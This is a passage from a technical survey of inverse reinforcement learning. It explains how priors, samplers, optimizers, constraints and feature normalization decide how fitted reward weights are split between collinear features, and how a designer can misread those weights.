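The global scale τ pulls all weights towards zero. The heavy tail of the Cauchy distribution allows some local scales λⱼ (unrelated to the penalty strength λ) to be large enough for their weights to avoid this shrinkage.

For the running example, take a spike at exactly zero and a slab with variance 1. The posterior probability of each combination comes from averaging the likelihood over the slab:

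| Prior probability π that a weight is nonzero | Only paving | Only lighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 50% | 0.6% |

The demonstrations show that at least one weight is nonzero, since the probability that neither feature matters is below 0.001% in each row. But whether one or both are nonzero depends almost entirely on π. A second identical feature cannot improve the fit, so the averaged likelihoods of "both" and "only paving" differ only by a factor of 1.1, which comes from the width of the slab.

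Researchers often summarize such a posterior by each feature's inclusion probability, the chance that its weight is nonzero. At π = 0.1 it is 53% each for paving and lighting. The agent certainly responds to at least one of them, but someone who read the two numbers separately might judge the evidence for each weak and drop both. With ten identical features and π = 0.01, each feature's inclusion probability would be only about 10%.

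At π = 0.1, the spike-and-slab prior gives each weight a posterior mean and standard deviation of 0.66 ± 0.68, almost the same as the 0.68 ± 0.72 under a Gaussian prior with variance 1, but the posteriors have different shapes. Weights near 0.7 are the most plausible under the Gaussian prior, whereas paving's weight under the spike-and-slab prior is almost always either zero or near 1.3.

The horseshoe prior has a similar effect without exact zeros. Its density rises without limit as a weight approaches zero, so for a fixed total it peaks where paving has all the weight and again where lighting does. With τ = 0.1 and a total of 1.386, the density is about 30 times as high when one feature gets 0.01 as when the two share the total equally.

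The form of the slab matters when features are correlated but not identical. *Comparing Spike and Slab Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection* (2018) examines a regression with two standardized features, one of which is already in the model. For a given least-squares estimate of the second feature's coefficient, the probability of including that feature falls as the squared correlation between the two features rises. It falls less when the slab treats the coefficients as independent than when the slab's covariance follows the correlations in the data. Two researchers with the same data and π but different slabs could therefore disagree about whether to include the second feature.

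Levine, Popović and Koltun used a related penalty for IRL in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They learned a reward that need not be linear in the features, with a relevance Λⱼ for each feature. They tried several sparsity penalties and got the best results with Σ log(Λⱼ + 1). For two identical features, the rest of their model depends only on the sum of the two relevances. If that sum is 4, the penalty is log 5 = 1.61 when one feature has all the relevance and 2 log 3 = 2.20 when the two share it equally. The log penalty therefore favors putting all the relevance on one feature, though it is the same whichever feature that is. An L1 penalty would be the same for any split. The experiments measured how well the learned policy performed, including in new environments, so they do not show whether the model selected the right features when several were correlated.

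### Why samplers get stuck

These posteriors rarely have explicit formulas, so researchers use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). An MCMC program moves through the space of weights in random steps, chosen so that the time it spends in each region is proportional to that region's posterior probability. It can explore one peak quickly but take a very long time to reach another.

*Bayesian Variable Selection in a Million Dimensions* (2022) explains why Gibbs samplers, which update one quantity at a time, have difficulty with highly correlated features. If either of two such features suffices to explain the data, the posterior concentrates on models that contain exactly one of them. Switching from one feature to the other takes two updates, and the intermediate model, which contains both features or neither, has low probability.

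In the running example, switching between paving and lighting can be slow even for a Gibbs sampler that averages over the weights exactly and updates only whether each feature is in the model. The sampler almost never passes through the model with neither feature, so it has to pass through the model with both. It switches about every ten sweeps at π = 0.1, about every 90 at π = 0.01, and about every 900 at π = 0.001, a natural setting when one of a thousand features is expected to matter. IRL samplers face a harder task because they generally cannot average over the weights exactly. To switch from paving to lighting, they must add lighting with a small weight, gradually transfer the total weight to it, and then drop paving, often solving a planning problem at every step.

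A simulation in *Scalable Importance Tempering and Bayesian Variable Selection* (2018) used 100 observations and 100 features, two of which were strongly correlated and had good explanatory power. In the run shown, the Gibbs sampler settled on the model that included only the first of the two, and it never dropped that feature or added the other. Its output would therefore show an inclusion probability of 100% for the first and 0% for the second. The paper proposes flattening the distribution for the feature being updated, which makes improbable intermediate models easier to visit, and then reweighting the samples to correct for the flattening. Updating several features together can also help. *From Estimation to Sampling for Bayesian Linear Regression with Spike-and-Slab Prior* (2023) gives an example in which such block updates switch between two peaks half the time, while a sampler that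 updates one feature at a time stays in each peak for exponentially long.

*Modular Markov chain Monte Carlo with application to multimodal sampling* (Park, 2026) tests its method on a spike-and-slab regression with two identical features. The posterior has separate peaks near (25, 0) and (0, 25). The method divides the space of coefficients into regions, roughly one per peak, and runs a chain confined to each. When a chain proposes a step into another region, the program records the proposal but keeps the chain where it is. The recorded rates give transition probabilities between regions, and the long-run distribution they imply gives each region's share of the posterior.

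If two features are identical and the prior is exchangeable, symmetry gives the two peaks equal probability, so a sampler that reports different means for the features has not run long enough. Symmetry doesn't determine the peaks' probabilities when the features have a correlation of 0.99. The peaks may then have different heights, and a difference in means caused by a stuck chain can be mistaken for a real result.

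Piironen and Vehtari encountered the same problem with the horseshoe when classifying ovarian cancer from 1,536 measurements on each of 54 tissue samples. One measurement that appeared relevant had an absolute correlation of at least 0.5 with 314 others. For each of the three largest coefficients, most posterior draws were near zero and some were far away. A standard diagnostic that compares separate chains, and should be close to 1, was 1.09, 1.20 and 1.05 for these coefficients, which indicates that the chains had not converged. This did not make the predictions drastically worse.

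Piironen and Vehtari also proposed a regularized horseshoe, which limits how large the biggest coefficients can become. It made sampling more robust but did not remove the separate peaks. They attribute those peaks directly to the assumption that only one feature in a correlated group has a nonzero coefficient, and they question that assumption. For future work, they suggest putting the sparse prior on combinations of features, such as principal components. In the running example, the components would be the total and the difference. A sparse prior on the difference would favour equal weights for paving and lighting, the opposite of its effect on the original weights.

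### Unequal variances and correlated priors

Nothing requires a designer to treat features alike. If the prior variances are v₁ and v₂ and both prior means are zero, the average weight of feature 1 at a given total is

E(w₁ | s) = s v₁/(v₁ + v₂)

Identical features share the total weight in proportion to their prior variances. Suppose the designer thinks people seldom care much about lighting and gives its weight a variance of 0.1, while paving gets 1. The 100 route choices then give estimates of 1.21 ± 0.37 for paving and 0.12 ± 0.30 for lighting. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the designer's prior, though someone who saw only the estimates would probably take it as evidence that the agent wants paving and cares little about lighting. Resolving the ambiguity this way is legitimate if the designer's opinion is sound, but the demonstrations have not tested that opinion.

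Priors can also correlate the weights. *Bayesian inference in high-dimensional linear models using an empirical correlation-adaptive prior* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses a prior whose covariance is proportional to a power k of the feature correlation matrix. For two standardized features with correlation r, the ratio of the prior variance of the weights' sum to that of their difference is (1 + r)ᵏ to (1 − r)ᵏ. At r = 0.99 and k = 1, the prior variance of the difference is 199 times smaller than that of the sum, which pulls the weights together. At k = −1 it is 199 times larger, and at k = 0 the two variances are equal.

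Liu and colleagues choose the power from the data. In a small example with two relevant features and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring features, a sufficiently large positive power selected both relevant features, while k = −1 selected only one. At a lower correlation, large positive powers also selected a third, irrelevant feature. If two features were identical, the data would fit every split of credit between them equally well, so the split could not guide the choice of power. Any positive power would force their weights to be equal, and a negative power would leave the prior undefined.

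### Priors shared across tasks

A nonzero prior mean shifts the split permanently. If the weights on two identical features have prior means m₁ and m₂ and equal variances, the posterior mean of their difference is m₁ − m₂ for any number of demonstrations.

Such priors are common when researchers fit several related tasks together. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty proportional to the squared distance between each task's weights and the average over all tasks, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on that average. Suppose earlier tasks included paved but dark routes and lit but unpaved ones, and gave average weights of 1.0 for paving and 0.2 for lighting. With a prior variance of 0.1 around those averages, the 100 choices in the running example give estimated weights of 1.08 for paving and 0.28 for lighting,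 each ± 0.25. The difference of 0.8 between the two weights comes entirely from the earlier tasks. Unlike a difference produced by a prior centred on zero, it reflects evidence about how people value the features separately, but it applies to this agent only if the agent resembles the earlier ones.

The method cannot supply that evidence if the features are identical in every task. The demonstrations for task i then do not affect the difference dᵢ between the two weights, and the update to dᵢ is proportional to −(dᵢ − d̄), where d̄ is the average difference over tasks. These updates sum to zero over the tasks, so with equal step sizes d̄ stays at its initial value while the difference in each task moves towards it. Close agreement between tasks would therefore result only from the penalty, even though it would look like replication.

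Gleave and Habryka tested their approach on a 9 by 9 grid of cells containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One simulated agent liked silver, another liked gold and a third liked both. With 1,000 trajectories from each of two agents, the method needed two trajectories from the remaining agent to find a near-optimal policy in all five runs. Learning from that agent alone took 50 or more trajectories even in the best case. A penalty strength of 0.1 gave higher and more consistent scores than 0.01 or 1. The experiment supports sharing a prior for imitation, but it does not test how the prior divides credit among named features, because the scores measure performance and the program learned a separate reward for each cell.

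In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) sort demonstrations into groups, learn the number of groups, and put independent Gaussian priors with variance 1 on each group's 16 feature weights. The features indicate the colours of the nearest and second-nearest objects. If every cell has exactly one nearest colour and one second-nearest colour, each set of eight indicators has the same ambiguity as the lane indicators. The default grid also had no blue or yellow objects, so the weights for those colours would stay at the prior.

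With two kinds of expert, the program grouped all 20 demonstrations correctly but matched the true weights poorly overall. The distance between the true and recovered weight vectors, scaled to length 1, averaged 1.355, close to the 1.41 that separates two perpendicular vectors. Katupilla and Lakshminath report that the program accurately recovered the features relevant to the reward, which is hard to reconcile with so large a distance.

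### Priors on state rewards

Ramachandran and Amir placed their priors on the reward of each state rather than on the feature weights. In the earlier grid, the upper first cell is both paved and lit, so its reward is w₁ + w₂. A prior on that reward is a prior on the total weight and assigns no probabilities to the ways of dividing it. The posterior over rewards can therefore be well defined even though no posterior over splits exists. To report weights, the designer has to add another rule, such as choosing the smallest weights that reproduce the average reward, and that rule determines the split.

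In the grid where the first cell is paved and the second is lit, the features correspond to different states, so a prior on state rewards does apply to the split. Independent Gaussian priors on those rewards act as they would on the weights. Ramachandran and Amir also suggested a Beta prior, with density peaks at the lowest and highest possible rewards, for planning problems in which a few states have high rewards and most have low ones. If the upper limit is high enough for one cell's reward to explain the agent's choices, this prior has separate peaks where only the paved cell has a high reward and where only the lit cell does, much like a spike-and-slab prior.

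"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also tests a prior that links the rewards of similar states. In adventure games where an agent looks for treasure in a dungeon, states that differ in one detail often have similar rewards. For example, whether a door is locked makes no difference once the agent has the treasure. A prior that encoded these links gave more accurate reward estimates than uniform or independent Gaussian priors. A designer could encode a belief about paved and lit cells in the same way, but only if the two features differ in some state.

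*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that posteriors over state rewards were non-Gaussian and sometimes tightly correlated. It sampled them with a method that uses the posterior's gradient to take longer steps. Separate error bars for each state would not show those correlations, just as separate error bars for paving and lighting don't show that the two weights must add up to a nearly fixed total.

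### Posterior mean or MAP estimate

Ramachandran and Amir gave a practical argument for using the posterior mean reward. For a fixed policy, the expected total reward is linear in the state rewards, so averaging the policy's value over the posterior gives the same result as computing its value once under the posterior mean reward. The policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward therefore has the smallest expected loss over the posterior.

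Choi and Kim constructed an example in which this policy contradicts the demonstrations. Five states form a chain. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 in the leftmost state, 1 in the rightmost and 0 in between, and the discount factor is 0.9. The demonstrator always takes the first action, which is optimal. The program is given the three middle rewards and infers the other two. Those two must lie between 0 and 1 and have Gaussian priors of variance 1 centred on their true values.

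The policy for the MAP reward matches the demonstrator's. The policy for the posterior mean takes the wrong action in the leftmost state, or in the two leftmost states under a uniform prior. The rewards that make the observed policy optimal form a convex region, so an average over that region would stay inside it. The posterior mean falls outside the region because the softmax likelihood also gives some probability to rewards outside it.

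The version with Gaussian priors favours the MAP estimate before any demonstrations are observed. Truncating the priors at 0 and 1 leaves their peaks at the true rewards of 0.1 and 1 but moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54, so the two ends of the chain have almost equal mean rewards. The version with the uniform prior is better evidence for Choi and Kim's argument because it doesn't give the MAP estimate this advantage.

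Their objection to the mean is also weaker for the split between identical features. Every split of a given total reproduces the demonstrations equally well, and averaging such splits gives another split of the same total. In the spike-and-slab example, weights of 0.66 and 0.66 predict the choices between routes A and B about as well as either peak does. They are misleading only as a description of the agent, which under that posterior probably cares about one feature and not the other. A MAP estimate would select one feature and omit the equally likely alternative.

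Choi and Kim's larger experiment shows that a prior can change the learned weights much more than it changes behaviour. They divided a 24 by 24 grid into 36 square regions and used one indicator feature per region. They drew the true weights from a Gaussian distribution and gave each algorithm ten trajectories of 50 steps. Weight error is the distance between the true and learned weight vectors. Value loss is the expert policy's reward minus the learned policy's, both calculated with the true weights.

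| Likelihood and estimate | Prior | Weight error | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, MAP | Uniform | 6.05 | 0.33 |
| Maximum entropy, MAP | True Gaussian | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Single actions, MAP | Uniform | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| Single actions, MAP | True Gaussian | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Single actions, posterior mean | Uniform | 3.27 | 1.38 |
| Single actions, posterior mean | True Gaussian | 0.86 | 2.21 |
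| Maximum margin planning | Gaussian | 0.85 | 10.74 |

With the maximum-entropy likelihood, the correct prior reduced the weight error by 86%, but the value loss fell only from 0.33 to 0.19. With the single-action likelihood, it made the weights far more accurate and the policy slightly worse. Maximum margin planning had nearly the same weight error as the best entries in the table but by far the worst policy, which Choi and Kim attribute to the small amount of data. The posterior mean's larger losses may be partly due to slow sampling, since the sampler needed much more computing time than the MAP method.

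The small weight errors may also be weak evidence of what the algorithms learned. Across six experiments with 36 to 1,024 features, the maximum-entropy fit with the true prior had errors of 0.83, 0.76, 1.22, 1.53, 2.33 and 3.13. If the true weights had a standard deviation of 0.1, setting every weight to zero would give errors of about 0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2. Choi and Kim give 0.1 as the variance, which would make these all-zero errors about three times as large. But the fit's errors are close to the all-zero errors for a standard deviation of 0.1, and so are those of maximum margin planning, despite its poor policies. This suggests that 0.1 may have been the standard deviation. If so, the prior improved the weight estimates mainly by shrinking them towards zero.

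The regions in this experiment do not overlap, so no two features rise and fall together. The table therefore shows that rewards are ambiguous in general, not how credit is divided between two collinear features.

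## Splits set by starting values, update rules and constraints

Without a penalty, which of the equally good splits a fit reaches depends on the starting weights, the update rule, and any constraints on the weights.

### Gradient ascent keeps the starting split

Gradient ascent repeatedly moves the weights a short distance along the slope of the log-likelihood, which is n times the feature mismatch. Let v be an undetermined direction, so that v·f has the same value k on every possible trajectory. Then

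v·(f̄ − E_w[f]) = k − k = 0

No step has a component along v, so v·w stays at its starting value. For identical features, w₁ − w₂ therefore never changes. In the running example, a run from (0, 0) ends at (0.693, 0.693), while a run from (1, −0.5) ends at (1.443, −0.057).

If the second feature counts lamps and route A has two, every step is proportional to (1, 2). A run from zero then ends at (0.28, 0.55), and lighting supplies 80% of the reward. An L2 penalty gives the same split in the limit of zero strength. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes the general result for linear regression, which is that gradient descent converges to the perfect fit closest to its starting point. Step size and random batches do not affect this, and neither does momentum if the run starts at zero.

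A random start therefore produces a partly random split, and training may end before a weak penalty removes the randomness. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv draw the starting weights from a normal distribution written N(0, 0.05). Their published algorithm subtracts 2λw from the gradient, with λ = 0.01, a learning rate of 0.05 and 200 passes. For two identical features, each pass multiplies the difference between the weights by 0.999, so 82% of the starting difference would remain at the end. With λ = 0.1, which they also tried, 13% would remain. They chose among these settings by the likelihood of the demonstrations, which does not depend on that difference. The remaining difference would be small in their case because the starting weights are small, but with λ = 0.01, starting weights with a standard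 deviation of 1 would leave a typical difference of more than 1.

Stopping early has a similar effect on nearly identical features. The earlier agent has best-fitting weights of 1.386 and 0 on two features with correlation 0.99. With a step size of 0.5 on the average log-likelihood, gradient ascent from zero reaches the best-fitting total weight almost exactly in two steps. The difference between the weights grows more slowly, reaching 39% of its final value after 100 steps and 99% after 1,000. Wu and colleagues stop their algorithm when the length of the mismatch vector falls below a threshold. In this example, a threshold of 0.01 would stop the run after two steps, with weights of 0.70 and 0.69.

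### Steps rescaled for each weight

Huang and colleagues replaced plain gradient ascent with Adam, a widely used optimizer, to stabilize training. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's slopes and a running average u of their squares, and changes the weight by

learning rate × mⱼ / (√uⱼ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With two lamps on route A, the lighting slope is always twice the paving slope, so m and √u are both twice as large for lighting. The factor of two cancels if ε is negligible, and both weights change by the same amount. From a zero start, Adam gives 0.46 to each, and lighting supplies 67% of the reward instead of 80%. With c lamps, lighting's share is c/(1 + c) under Adam and c²/(1 + c²) under gradient ascent.

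*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) proves a matching result for linear regression. If there is a perfect fit whose weights are equal in size and have the same signs as the features' correlations with the target, then the optimizers Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp all converge to it when their weights start at zero.

When the agent takes route A every time, the unpenalized weights grow without limit and the slopes shrink towards zero, so Adam's constant ε can matter. Once the slopes are far below ε, Adam's steps become proportional to them, and the weights grow further in the 1:2 ratio of gradient ascent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) describes a disagreement about whether to study this regime or the one where ε is negligible, as it usually is throughout a real run. *Watch Your Step* (2026) finds that the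 learning-rate schedule also affects the direction in which Adam's weights grow.

Gunasekar and colleagues explain that under gradient ascent, such unlimited growth eventually makes the starting weights irrelevant to the ratio. In practice this can take far too long. If the weights of two identical features start at 1 and −0.5, their difference stays at 1.5, so the larger comes within 10% of the smaller only when their sum reaches 31.5. With a step size of 0.5, that would take about 50 trillion steps.

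### Multiplicative updates

Exponentiated gradient multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it:

wⱼ ← wⱼ × exp(learning rate × slopeⱼ)

Ziebart and colleagues chose an online version of this rule for their taxi experiments because of its efficiency and what they called an L1-type regularizing effect. Arora and Doshi describe it as the standard way to solve for maximum-entropy weights, as does *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017).

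For identical features, the rule preserves the ratio of the weights, whereas gradient ascent preserves their difference. From starting weights of (0.01, 0.02), the rule ends at (0.46, 0.92) and gradient ascent ends at (0.69, 0.70).

With two lamps on route A, the factor for lighting is always the square of the factor for paving. If both weights start at a, they end at ax and ax², where x solves

ax + 2ax² = 1.386

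A start of a = 1 gives (0.62, 0.38), and a start of a = 0.01 gives (0.08, 0.65). The split approaches that of an L1 penalty, with all the weight on lighting, only as a approaches zero. Gunasekar and colleagues also show that, in linear regression, the rule has nearly the opposite effect if the weights must add up to one and start out equal. Among the weights that fit the data perfectly, it then finds those with the highest entropy, which are as even as the data allow.

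All the rules in this table reach P(A) = 0.80 with two lamps on route A. The last one, greedy coordinate ascent, changes only the weight with the steepest slope.

| Rule and start | w₁ (paved) | w₂ (per lamp) | Lighting's share of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent from 0 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 80% |
| Adam from 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 67% |
| Exponentiated gradient from 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 55% |
| Exponentiated gradient from 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 94% |
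| Greedy coordinate ascent from 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 100% |

Small changes to an update rule can change the solution it converges to. Gunasekar and colleagues studied a regression with the same feature values, 1 and 2. When they added momentum directly to the weights in exponentiated gradient, the solution depended on the amount of momentum. When they used natural gradient descent, which approximates exponentiated gradient's multiplicative update, the solution depended on the step size.

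In the taxi study, the miles by road type and the miles by speed class probably add up to the same total on every route. If so, and if the program doesn't rescale the weights between steps, exponentiated gradient preserves the ratio of the product of the road-type costs to the product of the speed-class costs. The published chart of road costs would then depend on the starting values. Ziebart and colleagues converted the costs to seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, which sets the overall scale but not how the cost is split between road type and speed.

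### Constraints on the weights

Requiring nonnegative weights rules out opposite signs but still allows every split of the total from (1.386, 0) to (0, 1.386). The constraint changes the result only when an update would otherwise make a weight negative. Gradient ascent from (2, 0) would end at (1.693, −0.307) without the constraint, but ends at (1.386, 0) with it.

The nonnegativity constraint is much weaker when features move in opposite directions. Suppose the designer replaces "lit" with "dark", which is 1 on route B and 0 on route A. The demonstrations then fix only the difference w₁ − w₂, at 1.386, so weights of (1.386, 0), (11.386, 10) and (101.386, 100) all satisfy the constraint and fit equally well.

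Some methods also fix the overall size of the weights. *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023) requires nonnegative weights that add up to one. Its method looks for weights under which small changes cannot improve the expert's policy. As in inverse optimal control, this condition does not determine the scale of the weights, and setting them all to zero also satisfies it, so the method needs a constraint of this kind to give a meaningful answer.

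Maximum-entropy IRL does determine the scale, so the same constraint gives odd results there. With identical features, it forces the total weight to be 1 instead of 1.386 and leaves the split open. If lighting has the value 1.2 on route A, lighting gets all the weight, because that brings the total reward as close as possible to 1.386. With two lamps, the only solution is (0.61, 0.39), and lighting supplies 56% of the reward. With ten lamps, lighting's share falls to 31%, whereas under an L2 penalty it always rises with the number of lamps.

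Requiring the squared weights to add up to one is no better, because it forces identical features to have different weights. Only two pairs of weights meet this constraint and have the right sum, (0.83, 0.55) and (0.55, 0.83).

An upper limit on each weight can force credit onto a second feature. If neither weight may exceed 1 and the total must be 1.386, the paving and lighting weights must each be at least 0.386. If the agent took route A 95 times in 100, the best total without the limit would be 2.94, so with the limit both weights would be 1.

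Designers sometimes fix a single weight. Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at −10 because this gave more accurate predictions than learning the weight. Any feature collinear with a fixed one gets the total minus the fixed weight. If a designer fixed lighting at −2 in the running example, paving would get 3.386.

### Normalizing features before the fit

Wu and colleagues divide each feature by its maximum in the dataset to compare contributions to the reward fairly. Huang and colleagues do the same to remove the influence of units and scales. Dividing by the maximum works for exactly proportional features but can fail when one feature equals another plus a constant.

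Suppose both routes pass the same eight lamps near the start and route A passes two more. The choice still depends on a difference of two lamps, but the maximum lamp count is now ten. The table shows lighting's share of the reward difference between the routes, for runs that start from zero and normalize both features the same way.

| Normalization | Lamp feature, route A | Lamp feature, route B | Share, gradient ascent | Share, Adam |
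|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 80% | 67% |
| Divide by maximum | 1 | 0.8 | 4% | 17% |
| Subtract minimum, divide by range | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Divide by standard deviation | 12.5 | 10 | 50% | 50% |

Dividing by the maximum almost removes lighting from the explanation, and a weak L1 penalty would remove it completely. In Huang and colleagues' model, speed is the feature most likely to lose credit this way. The candidate trajectories for each scene have target speeds within 5 metres per second of the initial speed, so on a fast road their speeds differ by only a fraction of the maximum. Absolute acceleration is less affected because it can fall to nearly zero. The maximum also depends on a single trajectory, so one unusual recording can change how a fit divides credit across the rest of the data.

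### MO-IRL

Minimum Observation IRL (MO-IRL), the algorithm of Mehrdad and colleagues, combines several of these influences. It learns nonnegative weights on costs, so a movement with a higher weighted sum is less likely. Every weight starts at 0.01. The program computes the best movement under the current weights, compares it with the demonstration and looks for a change Δw. If it keeps only the latest movement, as in the published tests, and compares only whole movements, Δw minimizes

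log(1 + γ exp(−Δw·δ)) + λ Σ|Δwⱼ| + (β/2) Σ Δwⱼ²

Here δ is the computed movement's cost features minus the demonstration's, and γ is larger when the computed movement is more probable under the current weights. The program first tries the full change. If the new movement is no closer to the demonstration in cost or in features, the program divides the change by four and tries again, stopping after ten attempts.

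The last two terms form an elastic net penalty on the change in the weights, rather than on the weights themselves. Mehrdad and colleagues intended it to keep the weights small and to let those of the most important features change first, but once the weights stop changing, the penalty is zero however large they are. A cost term whose value never differs between the computed movements and the demonstration keeps its starting weight of 0.01.

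Setting the derivative to zero shows how the program divides credit. If the L1 term is negligible and no weight reaches zero,

Δw = (p/β) δ

where p is the probability of the computed movement, relative to the demonstration, after the change. The final weights are therefore 0.01 plus a sum of feature gaps, one for each accepted step. Identical costs get identical weights, and a cost that is always twice another grows twice as fast, as under gradient ascent. The L1 term hardly alters this at the published settings of λ = 10⁻⁶ and β = 10⁻². It shifts w₂ − 2w₁ by about 0.0001 per full step.

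For costs that are only roughly collinear, the split depends on the path the weight updates take. Suppose the first computed movement exceeds the demonstration by 2 units of one cost and 1 of another, and the second exceeds it by 1 and 2. If the first update multiplies its gaps by 0.4 and the second by 0.1, the weights are 0.91 and 0.61. Swapping the multipliers gives 0.61 and 0.91.

The program can also compare the final parts of movements, a technique Mehrdad and colleagues call sub-sampling. This can separate features whose totals coincide, but sometimes without good reason. In the earlier grid with a paved first cell and a lit second cell, the final part of the upper path contains only the lit cell. Treating that part as a separate choice would give lighting the whole weight of 1.386 and paving none, even though the wall left the agent no choice at that point.

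Mehrdad and colleagues tested MO-IRL on a simulated point that must reach a target while avoiding one, four or five obstacles. They generated each demonstration from known weights and compared MO-IRL with two earlier methods, PI²-IRL and IS-IRL. MO-IRL finished after six iterations with one obstacle and after two with four or five. The table gives the cost of each method's movement under the true weights, divided by the cost of the demonstration. An asterisk marks movements that did not reach the target.

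| Obstacles | MO-IRL | IS-IRL | PI²-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 11.8* | 12.5* |
| 5 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 12.3* |

These results support MO-IRL as a way to reproduce movements. They do not test how it splits credit among collinear features, because Mehrdad and colleagues compared movements but did not compare the learned weights with the true weights.

The conflict between the goal cost and the state-size cost, mentioned earlier, explains some of the failures. Along a line from the start at 0 to the goal at g, the position parts of the two costs add up to

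w₁(x − g)² + w₂x² = (w₁ + w₂)(x − g w₁/(w₁ + w₂))² + constant

With equal weights, the combined cost is lowest halfway to the goal. A movement that stops there has more goal cost than the demonstration and less state-size cost, so MO-IRL raises the goal weight and lowers the state-size weight. Because the state-size weight starts at only 0.01, it can quickly fall to almost zero. A competing algorithm, PI²-IRL, left this weight too high, and in a later test the same failure left a simulated robot arm nearly still. With four obstacles, IS-IRL put so much weight on avoiding them that points starting behind them never reached the target.

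Mehrdad and colleagues also removed parts of MO-IRL in the four-obstacle test and ran the point from several starting positions:

| Parts included | Result |
|---|---|
| None of the three | Failed to recover a good cost |
| Sub-sampling | Some runs reached the target |
| Sub-sampling and step acceptance | All runs reached the target, several hit obstacles |
| Sub-sampling and regularization | Similar improvement, similar collisions |
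| All three | Best results |

The penalty and the step test each improved the behaviour. Both also change the optimization path and so may change the split, but the experiment did not vary the starting weights or the nonnegativity constraint.

In the robot-arm test, which had 37 cost features, Mehrdad and colleagues replaced the penalty with limits of 0 and 1 on every weight. With one computed movement and no penalty, the exact solution of the step problem sends each weight to 1 if the computed movement has more of that cost than the demonstration, and to 0 if it has less. The size of this difference no longer matters, so the weights of two costs that always rise together move toward the same limit, whatever the costs' units.

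After Mehrdad and colleagues moved the goal and obstacles, the arm avoided the obstacles under the learned weights but hit them under the weights that produced the demonstration. They suggest that small weight changes lead to smaller, better-balanced weights, but say this needs more study. In this experiment, however, only the limits and the step test could have kept the changes small.

Later versions for human reaching keep the penalty on changes in the weights but make it far weaker. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025) starts every weight at 0.05 and uses only an L2 term with β = 10⁻¹⁰. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses β = 10⁻⁹. Even a penalty this small makes the weights on exactly proportional costs change in proportion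 to the costs' sizes, unless a weight reaches zero.

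## When individual weights mislead a designer

Designers usually read fitted weights to shorten a feature list, compare two users, adjust a robot's behaviour or do some similar task. When features are collinear, the weights can mislead designers in each of these tasks, even if the model predicts the recorded choices well. The examples below use the 100 route choices and a penalty strength of λ = 10 unless noted.

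### Dropping features with small weights

Suppose route A is paved, lit and signposted, route B is none of these, and the designer lists all three features. An L2 fit gives each a weight of 0.39. If the designer then simplifies the model by deleting every feature with a weight below 0.5, all three are lost, and the predicted probability of route A falls from 0.76 to 0.50. If the designer had listed only paving, its weight of 0.90 would have passed the cut-off. In this example, the L2 weights sum to less than 1.386 however many identical features are listed, so with three or more, each weight always falls below the cut-off.

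Large feature values have the same effect. If route A had ten lamps, paving and lighting would both fail the cut-off, although their combined reward would be larger than that of the three features above.

A behaviour can be common even when its term has a small weight. In Morales and Ferreri's planner for side-by-side vehicles, the term for riding abreast has the smallest weight in the table, 0.53, against 6.00 for keeping to one's own lane. In simulation, the planner still held a conversational formation for 81% to 92% of the time in a clear aisle, compared with 53% to 56% for the human drivers, probably because the lane and separation terms already keep the vehicles close to that formation. A reader who ranked the terms by weight could wrongly conclude that the formation hardly matters.

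### Reading a zero as indifference

An L1 fit that processes paving first gives paving a weight of 0.85 and lighting a weight of 0. Suppose the designer concludes that the agent doesn't care about lighting and switches off the lamps on route A to save electricity. The model still predicts the agent will take route A 70% of the time. The table shows what would happen for three agents whose recorded choices would look the same.

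| Agent's true weights (paved, lit) | P(A) with lamps on | P(A) with lamps off |
|---|---|---|
| 1.386, 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.693, 0.693 | 80% | 67% |
| 0, 1.386 | 80% | 50% |

If the program had processed lighting first, the same data and penalty would have predicted a fall to 50%.

Some weights are zero because the designer set them to zero, as Morales and Ferreri did with the weight on how far one vehicle is ahead of the other. That zero is no evidence that drivers don't care about the distance.

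Listing only one of two collinear features hides the ambiguity altogether. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* observes that a reward is easier to identify with fewer features. But if the designer lists paving and omits lighting, the unique weight of 0.90 is labeled "paving" even though it represents the agent's response to both.

### Comparing two people

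Suppose two people each take route A in 80 of 100 trips. One person's data file lists paving first and the other's lists lighting first. An L1 fit by coordinate descent gives the first person a weight of 0.85 on paving and 0 on lighting, and gives the second person the reverse. The designer might then build paved paths for one and install lamps for the other, although their recorded behaviour is identical.

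A consistent feature order does not solve the problem when features are nearly identical. Suppose two people both have a true weight of 0.693 on each of two standardized features with correlation 0.99. If the designer fits each person's 100 demonstrations without a penalty, the two people's estimated weights on the first feature will differ by 0.80 on average, more than the true weight. The sums of their two estimated weights will differ by only 0.11 on average.

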